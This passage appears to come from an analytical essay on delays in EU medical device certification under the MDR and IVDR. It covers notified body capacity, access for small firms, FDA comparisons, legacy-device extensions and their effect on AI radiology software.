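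These times are counted from when the manufacturer signs a contract with the notified body, so they leave out the earlier steps. Signing happens within two months of the application in 65% of MDR cases and takes more than three months in about 18%. Before applying, manufacturers typically need 6 to 12 months to prepare an MDR application, according to a survey of 254 companies (Cernescu and Loh, 2025, *EU Commission publishes second survey results medical device availability*). The whole process, from first draft to certificate, thus commonly takes two to two and a half years.

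### Who caused the delays?

Manufacturers have mostly blamed a lack of notified bodies. In the early years of the transition, Citeline's *Industry Needs Direction And Support As Notified Body Powers Strengthen* described bodies that regularly turned manufacturers away for lack of capacity. MedTech Europe (2025) has called for better certification timelines, lower costs and clearer application requirements. In its survey, fewer companies chose Europe for a device's first launch than under the directives.

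Notified bodies have mostly blamed late and incomplete files. Gert Bos of the consultancy Qserve told Al-Faruque that notified bodies were contacting clients in 2024 to ask for their documents, and he described "massive procrastination". Some assessors already had too little to do because manufacturers had put applications on hold or were slow to answer questions.

Files often arrive incomplete. In February 2026, only 14 of 52 MDR bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that more than half of their submissions were complete on arrival. For diagnostics, it was 5 of 19. The MDR figure was somewhat better in June 2025, at 19 of 50.

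Team-NB reports starker figures, with 65% of MDR files lacking half of the necessary information and 42% of diagnostic (IVDR) files lacking three quarters. These percentages may be shares of notified bodies rather than of files, because the four IVDR shares in Team-NB's data are exactly five, three, two and two twelfths, as if twelve bodies had each given one answer. The figures still suggest progress for the MDR, where the share in the worst category fell from 57% in 2021 to 23% in 2025.

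An incomplete file isn't always the manufacturer's fault, because a company may be unable to find out what its assessor will regard as complete. The authorities have published more than 100 guidance documents on the two regulations, but only about 40% of respondents to the European Commission's public consultation thought this guidance made the law clearer. Manufacturers also complain that notified bodies interpret the same requirement differently.

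Incomplete files use up capacity, whoever is at fault. An assessor who requests missing documents and returns to the file three months later must reread much of it. Incomplete files also make assessment times more uneven, which lengthens the queue further.

In June 2025, the Austrian National Public Health Institute asked notified bodies how much of the time from contract to certificate was due to them and how much to the manufacturer. On average, they attributed 44% to themselves and 56% to the manufacturer for the MDR, and 40% and 60% for the IVDR. Individual MDR bodies estimated their own share at anywhere from 20% to 90%. These estimates come from one party to the dispute, but even at face value, the MDR average means that the notified body accounts for about seven months of a sixteen-month assessment, so an applicant with a perfect file would still have a considerable wait.

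The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they apply to different years. In October 2022, notified bodies cited a lack of resources for 61 of 232 refusals. By February 2026, lack of resources accounted for 30 of the 524 reasons they listed, or about 6%, and 48 of the 52 MDR bodies were accepting new clients. A shortage of assessors was probably the main constraint at first, and slow files have mattered more since about 2024.

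The European Commission similarly found that there were too few bodies in the first years, partly because designation took so long, but that stakeholders no longer see capacity as a main problem for medical devices. MDR bodies now have about as much capacity as bodies had under the directives. This evidence is limited, since the Commission's evaluation also found too little data on demand to determine whether the bodies have enough staff.

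The Commission reasonably left open whether there are enough notified bodies for diagnostics. Class D products, the riskiest diagnostics, made up 1,191 of the 3,418 IVDR applications in February 2026 because they have the earliest deadlines. Most of the newly covered tests are in lower classes, and many of their manufacturers have yet to apply. The nineteen notified bodies may be enough for current applications but far too few once those manufacturers apply.

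### From shortage to layoffs

By the end of 2025, notified bodies were complaining about a lack of work. Lawmakers had postponed the deadlines, and the Commission had proposed a reform that might reduce the requirements, so manufacturers had reason to wait. In the December survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, 48 of 52 MDR bodies and 14 of 19 IVDR bodies reported that manufacturers were asking to submit their technical documentation later. At 20 of the MDR bodies, this affected more than half of the files.

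New applications fell too. The MDR bodies in the Team-NB survey received about 5,040 in 2025, down from about 6,400 the year before, although the 2025 survey covered slightly more bodies. IVDR applications fell from 927 to 584.

The decline included AI products. Notified bodies received 86 MDR applications for devices that use AI or machine learning, half as many as in 2024, and issued 175 certificates for such devices, mostly from earlier applications. Under the IVDR, they received 19 applications for AI products and issued eight certificates, so few assessors can have had much practice with programs like the one that marks suspicious areas in tissue images.

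Team-NB reported that its members' employed assessment staff shrank by 8% in 2025, from 3,631 to 3,358 full-time equivalents, and their subcontractors by 21%, from 937 to 741. It wrote that notified bodies had been "forced to lay off staff" and that some might have to close. It concluded that their resources had exceeded the market's needs.

That conclusion is open to some doubt. The association represents the notified bodies, whom manufacturers had blamed for years, and it published the figures during a debate about reforming their work. Idle assessors in 2025 show only that capacity exceeded the files manufacturers chose to submit that year, and it might not have been enough if manufacturers had submitted everything they will eventually need to.

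The size of the cuts is also uncertain. Across all 53 bodies, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found almost no change in total assessment staff between June and December 2025. Employed staff grew by 4% and contractors fell by 11%. For the first half of the year, 35 of 51 bodies had reported no significant change in staff, 14 an increase and two a decrease. That is hard to reconcile with an 8% fall among most of the same bodies. A few large bodies may have made deep cuts, or the two surveys may count staff differently.

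Both surveys show that notified bodies cut contractors, who are the easiest to let go. The number of staff with clinical expertise also fell, from 992 full-time equivalents in June to 854 in December. These staff can judge whether the medical evidence supports a manufacturer's claims, and a notified body can't quickly replace them with general auditors.

The cuts make sense for a notified body, because nobody pays it to keep assessors ready for files that may arrive in two years. Demand may also never fully return, because products that manufacturers have dropped need no certificate. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR* (Eglovitch, 2026) cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of device companies had reduced their product ranges.

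But a lot of the old work remains. In December 2025, 22 of 52 MDR bodies and 10 of 19 IVDR bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had finished moving all the devices they meant to keep. No MDR body said that all of its clients had finished.

Under the current dates, medium-risk devices need their new certificates by December 2028. If an assessment takes 13 to 18 months, the last files have to reach the notified bodies between June and November 2027. If training takes another 12 to 18 months, the bodies should have hired any additional assessors for these files between December 2025 and November 2026. For much of that time, they had too little work for their existing assessors. If a body closes in the meantime, a replacement will need about two years just to get its designation.

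## Which manufacturers are assessed first

How soon a company is assessed depends a lot on the steps before the review. The company has to find a notified body that holds the right designation and is taking new clients, get its application accepted, sign a contract and get a review date. It can fail or fall behind at any of these steps, and official statistics cover only the later ones.

### First contact

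In 2022, the twelve-person company with the tissue program could have written to several notified bodies and been turned away by all of them. That July, the consultant John Minier had two clients seeking their first European certificates, and two notified bodies, BSI and Ireland's NSAI, had already answered "no new clients". He asked on a professional forum whom else he could try. In *Notified Body Availability*, the Amsterdam lawyer Erik Vollebregt (2022) suggested approaching every body designated for the product, not just the usual names, because those with a narrow designation were generally less busy. This is sensible advice, but a company with an unusual product may find that only the big, busy bodies cover it.

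Minier's clients wouldn't appear in the official count of refusals, because the Austrian National Public Health Institute counts only formal applications, not earlier contacts. By February 2026, notified bodies had refused 989 of about 31,900 MDR applications, or 3%. A body that turns companies away by email will report few refusals, even if it is very short of staff.

Access has since improved. In October 2024, 49 of 50 MDR bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that they took new clients. In December 2025, 48 of 52 MDR bodies and 17 of 19 IVDR bodies said the same. But a body that says it takes new clients may accept makers of wound dressings and have nobody free to assess software.

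### Access by company size

The most cited figures on small and medium-sized companies (SMEs, those with fewer than 250 employees) come from MedTech Europe, the industry association, which surveyed its members and those of national associations. MedTech Europe's *Transition to the IVD Regulation* (2023) covers diagnostics, and MedTech Europe (2022) covers other medical devices.

| Survey | Respondents | Large companies with a designated notified body | SMEs with one |
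|---|---|---|---|
| IVDR, July 2021 | 33 large, 82 SMEs | 75% | 36% |
| IVDR, October 2022 | 33 large, 77 SMEs | 94% | 47% |
| MDR, April 2022 | 102 large, 373 SMEs | about 95% | 70% to 85% |

The MDR figure for SMEs is a range because 15% had no notified body and another 15% had one still waiting for MDR designation.

These survey results may overstate manufacturers' difficulties, because MedTech Europe wants more notified bodies and longer deadlines, and companies in trouble may be keener to answer. But the results could also understate the difficulties, since the smallest manufacturers often belong to no association and have nobody to fill in a forty-question survey. MedTech Europe expected that many SMEs had not taken part, and nobody knew how many diagnostics makers there were in Europe.

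The IVDR samples are also small. Even if the 77 SMEs had been a random sample, the 47% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The improvement since 2021 might therefore be due to chance, although the gap between large and small companies is much too wide to be.

Some companies lacked a contract for reasons other than being refused one. In the IVDR survey, 48% of SMEs said they lacked access because their notified body had not yet obtained its designation. Only nine respondents said they were unable to switch to a designated body. Switching adds work because the new body has to certify the company's quality system again before it can start assessing the products. Some respondents complained of fees or unanswered messages, and others lacked the staff to pursue a contract.

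Between the two IVDR surveys, the number of notified bodies grew only from six to seven. The share of large companies without a contract fell from 25% to 6%, while the share of SMEs without one fell from 64% to 53%. Large companies therefore seem to have got a disproportionate share of the new places when places were very scarce.

Making riskier tests doesn't seem to have helped manufacturers much in getting assessed sooner. Manufacturers without a contract made about a quarter of all tests already on sale, but 51% of those in class D, the riskiest class. This is probably partly because notified bodies had only recently begun assessing class D.

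In the MDR survey, by contrast, large and small companies reported similar waits after applying, most often 13 to 18 months. But large companies had applied for 57% of the quality system certificates they would need by 2024, while SMEs had applied for 25%. This fits the prediction from queueing theory that much of the shortage affects newcomers while they are still outside the queue. Because respondents chose among broad time bands, the survey could have missed a difference of a few months between the waits of large and small companies.

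### Why a list of clients says little

Small and medium-sized enterprises made up about 90% of notified bodies' MDR clients of known size and 86% of their IVDR clients in December 2025, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute. Fourteen of the MDR notified bodies estimated their figures.

These shares can occur even when access is very unequal. Suppose there are 1,000 manufacturers, 950 of them SMEs and 50 large. If 47% of the SMEs and 94% of the large companies have a notified body, as in the 2022 survey, the clients are 447 SMEs and 47 large companies. SMEs are then 90% of the clients, even though more than half of SMEs have no notified body.

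One would need to know how many manufacturers of each size need a certificate. The European Commission's estimate that around 90% of medical technology companies are small or medium-sized doesn't provide these numbers, because it includes companies that certify their own products and about half of the MDR clients are based outside the EU. A client list also doesn't show how long anyone has waited, since a company that signed its contract last week counts the same as one that has held a certificate for years.

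### Reasons for refusal

Once a company has formally applied, the notified body may still refuse. These are the reasons that MDR bodies gave in three of the surveys by the Austrian National Public Health Institute:

| Reason | October 2022 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product outside the body's designation | 66 | 685 | 156 |
| Incomplete application | 24 | 144 | 131 |
| Wrong classification, or not a medical device | 32 | 114 | 85 |
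| Insufficient resources | 61 | 14 | 30 |
| Wrong assessment procedure | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| Other | 37 | 297 | 109 |

These are meant to be running totals, so the drop from 685 to 156 in the first row must reflect changes in how the bodies count. The shares within each survey are safer to compare. "Insufficient resources" had fallen to 1% of the reasons by 2024, even lower than in 2026, while "outside the designation" rose from 28% to 54% and then fell to 30%.

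A company that applied to the wrong body loses only some time, because it can look up a suitable one in the Commission's database. When a body has no free staff, the company has to wait or try another, which may be just as busy.

The distinction is less clear for novel products. A body needs people who understand a technology to be designated for it, so a shortage of those people may be recorded as "outside the designation" instead of "insufficient resources". If only three bodies in Europe cover a technology, most bodies will refuse applications for it as outside their designation, which sounds like the applicant's mistake. Makers of novel products are also more likely to get the classification wrong, or to disagree with the notified body about it, because there are fewer precedents. How often this happens is unknown because the published reasons aren't broken down by product type.

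The IVDR figures are even less useful to the twelve-person company. One notified body made 127 of the 145 refusals up to February 2026, and the bodies gave only 20 reasons, twelve of which were "other".

### From contract to review

An accepted applicant then needs a contract. This took at most two weeks for about 17% of MDR files and more than six months for 5.5%. Existing clients are probably overrepresented among the quick contracts, because the body already knows them, but the figures don't separate them from newcomers.

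After that, the wait depends on which specialists the product needs. BSI, one of the notified bodies that had turned Minier away, was accepting applications for every type of device by March 2026. In BSI's *Capacity and lead times* (2026), these are the average times between submission of a complete file and the start of its review:

| Type of product | Wait before the review starts |
|---|---|
| Orthopaedic and dental devices | 1 month |
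| Vascular devices | 2 months |
| Wound care | 3 months |
| Diagnostics | at least 4 months |
| Software, with or without AI | 5 months |
| Active implants, such as pacemakers | 5 months |

The wait for software had just grown by a month while notified bodies were complaining of too little work, which is another example of the problem of divided queues. The order of assessment also has no obvious connection with risk, since a hip implant can wait one month and a contraceptive four.

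Few outsiders can make such comparisons across notified bodies. BSI was still the only notified body that published its lead times when the Commission published links to the bodies' fee lists, according to Medtech Insight's *European Commission Publishes Links To Notified Bodies’ Medtech Fees*.

### Paying for a place

BSI's *Our Excellence Pathways* (2026) describes two kinds of review. In a standard review, BSI sets the date after it receives the file. In a dedicated review, the manufacturer books a slot based on when it expects to finish the file, and can talk to the assessor throughout.

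The advance booking can matter more than the conversation. If a software company finishes its file in August and the wait is five months, a standard review starts in January. By booking in March for August, the company can have the assessor start as soon as the file arrives. The conversation may also save time, since BSI (2025) told manufacturers that avoiding formal questions can shorten a review by one to two months. BSI does not promise a certificate or completion within a set number of days.

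BSI's published fees include no separate price for a dedicated review. It seems to cost more than a standard review, because BSI advertised the service "at standard pricing" as a benefit for devices on its priority pathway for breakthrough products. Other applicants may not wait longer if BSI uses the extra money to hire more assessors, but if the same assessors do both kinds of review, each slot reserved for a dedicated review is unavailable to standard files.

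The ordinary fees are already a greater burden on small companies. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities (EUR)* (2026) lists an MDR application fee of €6,048 and a file review rate of €4,032 per day, with reviews normally taking 4 to 12 days. An eight-day review costs €32,256 regardless of the manufacturer's size. Application fees vary a good deal between bodies, and TÜV Rheinland's *List of Standard Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities* (2025) gives €2,480.

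Discounts for small companies are mostly modest. BSI scales its annual maintenance fee and the length of its audits to the number of employees, and Eurofins' *List of Standard Fees* has similar terms. In TÜV NORD's *List of Basic Fees for Conformity Assessment Services of Medical Devices* (2026), companies with up to five employees pay €275 an hour and larger companies pay €325.

### Firm size and drug approval in the United States

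American drug data allow a rough comparison of waiting times for similar products from different companies, which European data don't. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews every new drug itself, so companies can't choose an assessor or be turned away by a busy one, but its reviewers also have limited time.

*Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval* (Olson, 1997) examined applications that the FDA reviewed between 1990 and 1992. After controlling for differences between the drugs, Olson found that the FDA was faster to review applications from companies that were less diversified and spent relatively more on research. She argued that reviewers use such traits as signals. They can't be certain that a drug is safe, so a company's reputation makes them more or less willing to approve it.

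*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) covers 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, including many that the agency never approved. After 15 months, the FDA had approved over 40% of the applications from the largest companies and 15% of those from small ones. In the paper's statistical model, the expected approval time was two years shorter for the biggest company in the sample than for a company with no sales.

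That effect was less than half as large when they excluded unapproved drugs. Studies of only successful applications can therefore miss much of small firms' disadvantage, and Europe's reported certification times cover only successful applications. But small companies may also submit weaker drugs. If so, treating drugs that will never be approved as merely late makes the agency look slower with small companies than it is. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that unapproved drugs are of lower quality.

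Their main question was why size helps. They tested several explanations:

- *Familiarity.* Companies with about six more earlier applications got approval about three months sooner. This accounted for 30% to 55% of the advantage of large firms.
- *Political influence.* If influence bought speed, American companies should do better than foreign ones and old companies better than young ones. Foreign companies were about two months faster, and older ones were slower. Lobbying had no consistent effect once the model included the number of earlier applications.
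- *Pressure from patients.* Drugs for diseases with heavy press coverage moved faster, and large companies may be better at choosing such diseases.

Familiarity could mean that the FDA has learned about the company or that the company has learned how to deal with the FDA. Carpenter and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, partly because older companies had no advantage, but they don't consider the matter settled. The difference matters to a newcomer because it can hire a consultant who knows what reviewers want but has to build its own track record with the FDA.

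Some of the trust may also be misplaced. *Arbiter of science* (2012), a study of 839 drugs approved between 1990 and 2004, found that companies with high scientific standing got faster approval, and that standing in unrelated fields mattered more than standing in the drug's own field. If reviewers used reputation only to judge the drug, standing in its own field should matter more. The effect was stronger after a major product withdrawal, when reviewers presumably had the most reason to fear a mistake.

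In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. The evidence is mixed on whether this reduced these advantages. Olson (2000), in *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms*, compared drugs approved between 1990 and 1995 and found that differences between companies mattered less after the change. In a longer sample, Carpenter and colleagues found that the effect of earlier applications fell by half, but the advantage of large companies was almost the same before and after 1992.

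Staffing clearly affected overall review speed. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) estimated that every 100 additional FDA staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months. But as Olson points out, the fees also gave the agency a financial incentive to process more applications, so extra capacity may not fully explain why familiarity had a smaller effect.

### The first product of its kind

For the twelve-person company, having a program unlike anything the assessors have seen may matter more than being new to the notified body. The best-known estimate comes from the economist Ariel Stern, who compared the first device in a new category with the second. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* reports her finding that approval took about 34% longer for the first. If the second device needs 12 months, the first needs about 16. One reason is that regulators can issue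 guidance after the first case, which later applicants can use.

With drugs, by contrast, later entrants seem to wait longer. Carpenter and colleagues estimated that each drug already approved for a disease added about 0.2 months to the review of the next, so the tenth drug took about two months longer than the first. The effect disappeared when they compared drugs only within broad disease groups, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect of familiarity.

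They attribute the pattern to patients, who press hard for a first treatment and less hard once they have one. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker and colleagues, 2010) develops this into a formal model in which regulators can favor early entrants even when later products are better. This can happen because companies influence the regulator or because the first product satisfies the patients who were demanding one.

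A less political explanation is that reviewers who know an older drug well have more to compare a new one with, and so more questions to ask. Francisco Polidoro studied 291 drugs approved over 35 years and found that the FDA took longer to approve a new drug when it knew more about older drugs for the same condition. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Old Drug Standards Delay New Drug Approvals* (2020), more than half of the newer drugs took over 20 months when there was much information about older ones, compared with 20% when there was less.

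The device and drug results may be compatible. The first drug for a disease goes through a familiar trial, and reviewers know how to read the results. With the first device in a category, reviewers may have to work out which tests would show that it works. The tissue program is more like the first device, and no large group of patients is demanding it. I expect it to wait longer than a later competitor, though Stern's 34% comes from another regulator and may not apply to notified bodies.

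### Scarcity, experience and fixed costs

Established companies would have some advantages even if assessors were not scarce. One is that they can spread the fixed cost of a certificate over more products. Based on MedTech Europe's 2022 figures, large companies expected to need one certificate for about every 113 devices that required certification, and SMEs one for about every 37.

Costs may not explain everything. In the IVDR survey, manufacturers' main reason for dropping products was that revenue didn't justify the cost of compliance. SMEs gave this reason somewhat less often than large companies did. They made up 70% of respondents but 62% of those who gave it, the figure MedTech Europe stressed.

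Experience is another advantage that doesn't depend on a queue. A company that has been through an assessment knows what a complete file looks like, and its assessor already knows its procedures. Some of this familiarity reduces the work needed for the next assessment.

Scarcity matters most when a manufacturer is first looking for an assessor. In 2021 and 2022, it probably decided whether many small companies got one. Since about 2024, most assessment bodies have been open to new clients, and fixed costs and experience probably explain more of small companies' remaining disadvantage than scarcity does. Software is a likely exception, given BSI's five-month wait.

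Scarcity can also make the other two advantages more valuable. A notified body with idle staff has reason to take on an inexperienced manufacturer with a disorganized file, while a fully booked one can choose the client that has ten products and knows the process. Familiarity had a weaker effect after the FDA hired more reviewers, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

A head start based on experience also does not necessarily favour safer products. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, models companies that decide how much to test before they apply, with testing cheaper for large companies. In the model, when the testing period is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large companies and to reject good ones from small companies. The pattern reverses when the testing period is long.

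Comparing 2025, when demand was low, with the period around the 2028 deadlines could test in Europe the prediction that newcomers fall further behind existing clients when assessors are busy. This would require notified bodies to record when each file arrived and whether the manufacturer was already a client.

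## What stays on sale while it waits

Waiting for a notified body hurts a manufacturer much less if its product is already on the market. Since 2020, EU lawmakers have passed four laws that keep older products available during the change to the MDR and IVDR. These products, usually called legacy devices, are still sold under a certificate or declaration from the old directives. Their makers can keep selling them for years before they pass the new assessment, while the maker of a new product has to wait for the certificate.

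### How the deadlines moved

The MDR was due to apply from May 2020. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, the European Parliament and Council postponed it by a year in *Regulation (EU) 2020/561* (2020). According to Citeline's *EU’s MDR One-Year Delay Now Official*, the industry had spent a year lobbying for this delay, but lawmakers granted it because of COVID-19. The postponement also gave manufacturers another year to declare new products under the old rules. Products that met those rules in time could stay on sale until May 2024.

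Diagnostics had a bigger problem. As EUbusiness explains, the IVDR originally gave extra time only to the roughly 8% of tests that had needed a notified body's certificate under the old directive. Makers of other tests that newly needed a certificate would have had to get one by 26 May 2022 from the six or seven notified bodies then available. Four months before that deadline, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/112* (2022) gave them until 2025, 2026 or 2027, depending on the risk class. Manufacturers had to keep following the old directive and leave the product essentially unchanged, but they had no deadline for applying to a notified body.

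*Regulation (EU) 2023/607* (European Parliament and Council, 2023) added such a date when it extended the deadlines for medical devices other than diagnostics. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1860* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) did the same for diagnostics when it extended their deadlines for a second time. The table shows the resulting dates. The MDR's risk classes run from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III.

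| Legacy product | Previous end date | Current end date | Maker had to apply by | And sign an agreement by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class III devices, most class IIb implants | May 2024 | December 2027 | May 2024 | September 2024 |
| Other class IIb, class IIa, sterile or measuring class I | May 2024 | December 2028 | May 2024 | September 2024 |
| Self-certified devices that now need a notified body | May 2024 | December 2028 | May 2024 | September 2024 |
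| Diagnostics with an old certificate | May 2025 | December 2027 | May 2025 | September 2025 |
| Self-certified diagnostics, class D | May 2025 | December 2027 | May 2025 | September 2025 |
| Self-certified diagnostics, class C | May 2026 | December 2028 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Self-certified diagnostics, class B and sterile class A | May 2027 | December 2029 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

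Riskier products have earlier deadlines, so risk has some influence here on the order of assessment. The influence is weak for medical devices, because all makers had the same application deadline and the end dates are only a year apart.

The 2023 law also revived some expired certificates, if the maker had signed with a notified body before the expiry date or a national authority had made an exception. It removed distributors' deadline for clearing their stock so that nobody would have to throw away safe devices.

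### A place in the queue as permission to sell

A manufacturer that applied and signed in time may sell its legacy device until the end date, whether or not an assessor has started reviewing it. A manufacturer that missed either deadline lost the extension, even if its device was just as safe.

Legacy devices must still comply with the old directive and must not pose an unacceptable risk. Their makers also need a quality management system that meets the new rules, and must follow the new rules on reporting incidents and monitoring products after sale. But if a maker certified its own product, an outsider may never have checked the technical file.

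If the twelve-person company had finished its tissue program before 26 May 2022, it could probably have certified the program itself, as most diagnostics makers did. It could then have kept selling the program until December 2028, provided it applied for third-party assessment in time and signed an agreement by September 2026.

Delay costs a company less when its device has legacy status. Suppose two companies could each sell €50,000 worth of software a month, and assessment takes 16 months. The newcomer loses €800,000 in sales while it waits, whereas the company with the legacy device loses none and can put off much of the expense of preparing its technical documentation. The extension laws set deadlines for applying and signing but not for submitting the complete documentation, which helps explain why so many manufacturers were asking in 2025 to submit theirs later.

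The two extensions for diagnostics roughly test the prediction that an extension just moves the rush to the new deadline unless it sets an earlier deadline for applying. By 2024, the European Parliament and Council had concluded from the numbers of applications and certificates that the transition was not on course, and that the risk of shortages was greatest for class D. This fits the prediction, although there were also still too few notified bodies for diagnostics. For medical devices, which did have an earlier deadline for applying, thousands of applications arrived around May 2024. That deadline brought applications forward, but many were incomplete.

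Even the newer deadlines encourage manufacturers to wait until the last minute. BSI, a notified body, urged makers of self-certified class C tests not to wait until 26 September 2026 to sign. It has a commercial interest in early signing, but it also has to find staff for everyone who signs in the final week.

### What the maker may not change

A legacy device loses its status if the maker significantly changes its design or intended purpose. *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (Medical Device Coordination Group [MDCG], 2023) explains which changes count as significant. The MDCG consists of representatives of all the member states. Its guidance is not legally binding, but manufacturers and notified bodies use it to judge individual cases. The group has a similar document for diagnostics (MDCG, 2022).

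For software, the guidance gives examples on both sides of the line:

| The maker may do this | The maker needs a new certificate first |
|---|---|
| Fix a bug so that the program meets its original specification | Change an algorithm in a way that may alter the diagnosis or treatment |
| Install security updates | Add a medical feature that may change the diagnosis or treatment |
| Make the program respond faster | Replace a required user input with an automatic control loop |
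| Add languages or change the layout | Present medical data in a new format |
| Remove a disease or patient group from the intended purpose | Add a disease or patient group |

None of the permitted changes may worsen the balance of risk and benefit. The manufacturer makes and documents this judgement, and should ask its notified body if in doubt. The notified body can confirm in writing that a change is minor, but it can't issue a new certificate under the old directive.

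The guidance doesn't discuss machine learning, but retraining a model on more images will usually be a significant change, because it will change the model's output for some patients and may alter their diagnosis. This is true even if the new version is more accurate. The flowchart that accompanies the examples is stricter still, since its single question on the subject covers any "change of an algorithm".

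Fixes for dangerous faults are a partial exception. A change does not count as significant if a national authority has accepted it as a corrective action, meaning a step to remove the cause of an actual or potential problem. So a manufacturer can repair a program that misses tumours because of a fault, but it can't release a version that finds more tumours because it was trained on better data.

This rule stops a company from gradually turning an old approval into permission to sell an entirely different product. It also means that software stays as it was in 2021 unless the maker gets it through the full assessment. In 2015, Eyenuk, a Californian company, CE-marked its program for detecting eye disease in diabetics. Medtech Insight's *SME Success* reports that the company gained approval for two more uses of the program with its MDR certification. Adding those uses to a legacy device would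 have been a significant change.

### Rule 11

A lot of medical software did not need a notified body until the MDR introduced Rule 11. Under this rule, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Monitoring software has its own provisions, and all other software is class I. Many diagnostic AI tools therefore need a notified body (*State of the art review of AI in renal imaging*).

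The rule covers programs that read X-rays and other scans of the body, but not the tissue program, which falls under the IVDR.

The effect is easiest to see in radiology, because researchers have kept a public register of its AI products. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 CE-marked products on sale in 2020, before the MDR applied. Of these, 32 were in class I, so their makers had certified them without an outside assessor, and 53 were in class IIa. The researchers could not establish the class of the other 15. Similar products, including programs that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays, were sometimes in different classes, so one company could have gone through an external audit while its competitor signed its own declaration.

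The most recent breakdown by class and law comes from Obuchowicz, Lasek and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology*:

| Risk class | Old directive | MDR |
|---|---|---|
| I | 58 | 1 |
| IIa | 66 | 49 |
| IIb | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 125 | 80 |

The list has 222 products, including eight of unknown class and nine with no certification. More than three years after the MDR took effect, about 61% of the products with a known status were still under the old directive. Class I products made up 46% of those under the old directive, but only one of the 80 under the MDR. The 58 self-certified products were about a quarter of the list.

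The register has grown since then. An undated listing in Grand Challenge's *Radiology* has 244 products. Some well-known ones are listed under the old directive, such as BoneXpert (class I), which estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, and HeartFlow (class IIa), which assesses blood flow in the heart's arteries. *Radiologie-AI anno 2025* (van Leeuwen, 2025) described the number of products as still rising slowly while takeovers reduced the number of companies.

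### Did the MDR keep new programs out?

New radiology products became much rarer after 2020. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, counted 173 products in March 2023 and sorted them by the year in which they reached the market:

| Year | New products |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 33 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021 | 24 |
| 2022 | 4 |

The timing suggests that the MDR contributed, since self-certification of this software ended in May 2021. Antonissen and colleagues name the MDR as a likely cause, along with a saturated market that had become less interesting to investors, but the two effects can't be separated using the yearly totals.

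The fall may also be less steep than it looks. *How AI should be used in radiology* drew on the same register and recorded twelve additions between March and September 2022 alone. Some of these products may have launched earlier, and the two studies used different inclusion criteria, but the count of four new products in 2022 is probably too low.

Hospitals can have trouble finding out whether a legacy program may still be sold. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025) looked at programs that detect bleeding in the brain. Some had certificates due to expire by 2024, and none of the companies had disclosed anything about a move to the MDR. The reviewers suspected these programs might no longer be eligible for sale. But the expiry date alone doesn't show whether they are, because the 2023 extension depends on whether the company applied and signed in time. A hospital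 would have to ask the company for proof.

### An old program, its successor and a rival

Suppose a company finished a program in March 2021 that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays. It put the program in class I and signed the declaration itself. In the company's own tests, the program finds 80 of every 100 tumours. The company has since trained a second version that finds 90, and a newcomer has built a rival program that also finds 90.

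The established company can apply for a certificate for the second version and keep selling the first. The 2023 law explicitly allows this, since the application may concern "a device intended to substitute" the legacy device. The company applies in May 2024 and signs in September. If both companies submit complete files in January 2025 and assessment then takes 16 months, the second version and the rival both reach the market in May 2026. Until then, hospitals can buy only the oldest and least accurate of the three programs.

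In hospitals that see 1,000 patients with such tumours during those 16 months, the old program finds 800. If the makers' own figure of 90% is right, either new program would find 900, so the wait leads to 100 more missed tumours. But the assessment is meant to check that figure, and if the new programs find only 70% when hospitals use different scanners, the wait prevents 100 missed tumours instead. With these numbers, delay does harm on average if the makers' claims are more likely than not to hold up. Nobody outside the company has checked the old program's 80% either, which weakens this comparison.

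The established company also has little reason to hurry. It could submit the second version's file in mid-2027, get the certificate in late 2028 and sell the old version throughout. Competition from the newcomer would push it to move faster, but that can't begin until the newcomer has its own certificate. A long queue therefore protects the old version from competition and weakens the company's incentive to replace it.

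### Shortages and old evidence

The case for the extensions rests mainly on how many certificates had to be replaced and how quickly notified bodies could replace them. At the pace of the year to February 2026, they would not finish replacing the 25,000 or more old device certificates outstanding in May 2024 until about September 2028, more than four years later. This estimate is rough, because some of the certificates they issued that year were for new products and one new certificate may replace several old ones. Still, it is hard to see how the bodies could have met the original deadline of May 2024, whoever was to blame for the delay.

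If lawmakers had kept to that deadline, patients could have lost devices that doctors had used for years without trouble. In the 2023 law, the European Parliament and Council cited reports from health professionals of an imminent risk of shortages, but gave no figures. A blood bank, for instance, can't stop screening donations while it waits for the paperwork on its class D tests. Since January 2025, manufacturers have also had to give six months' notice, except in exceptional circumstances, if they expect to stop supplying a product and this could seriously harm patients.

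Orphan devices, which treat or diagnose rare conditions, sell in small numbers, so a certificate may cost more than the product earns. An extension keeps them on sale for a few more years but doesn't change that calculation. A maker could apply without firmly intending to finish certification, sell until 2028 and then withdraw the product. The application fee is small, although the maker also needs a compliant quality system.

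The main objection is that patients still rely on products approved with weaker evidence. Lawmakers adopted the MDR in 2017 largely because of failures under the old directives, yet some implants can stay on sale under those directives until the end of 2027 and some diagnostics until the end of 2029. The extension does not lower current safety requirements, as the 2023 law states, but it postpones the date by which thousands of products must meet them.

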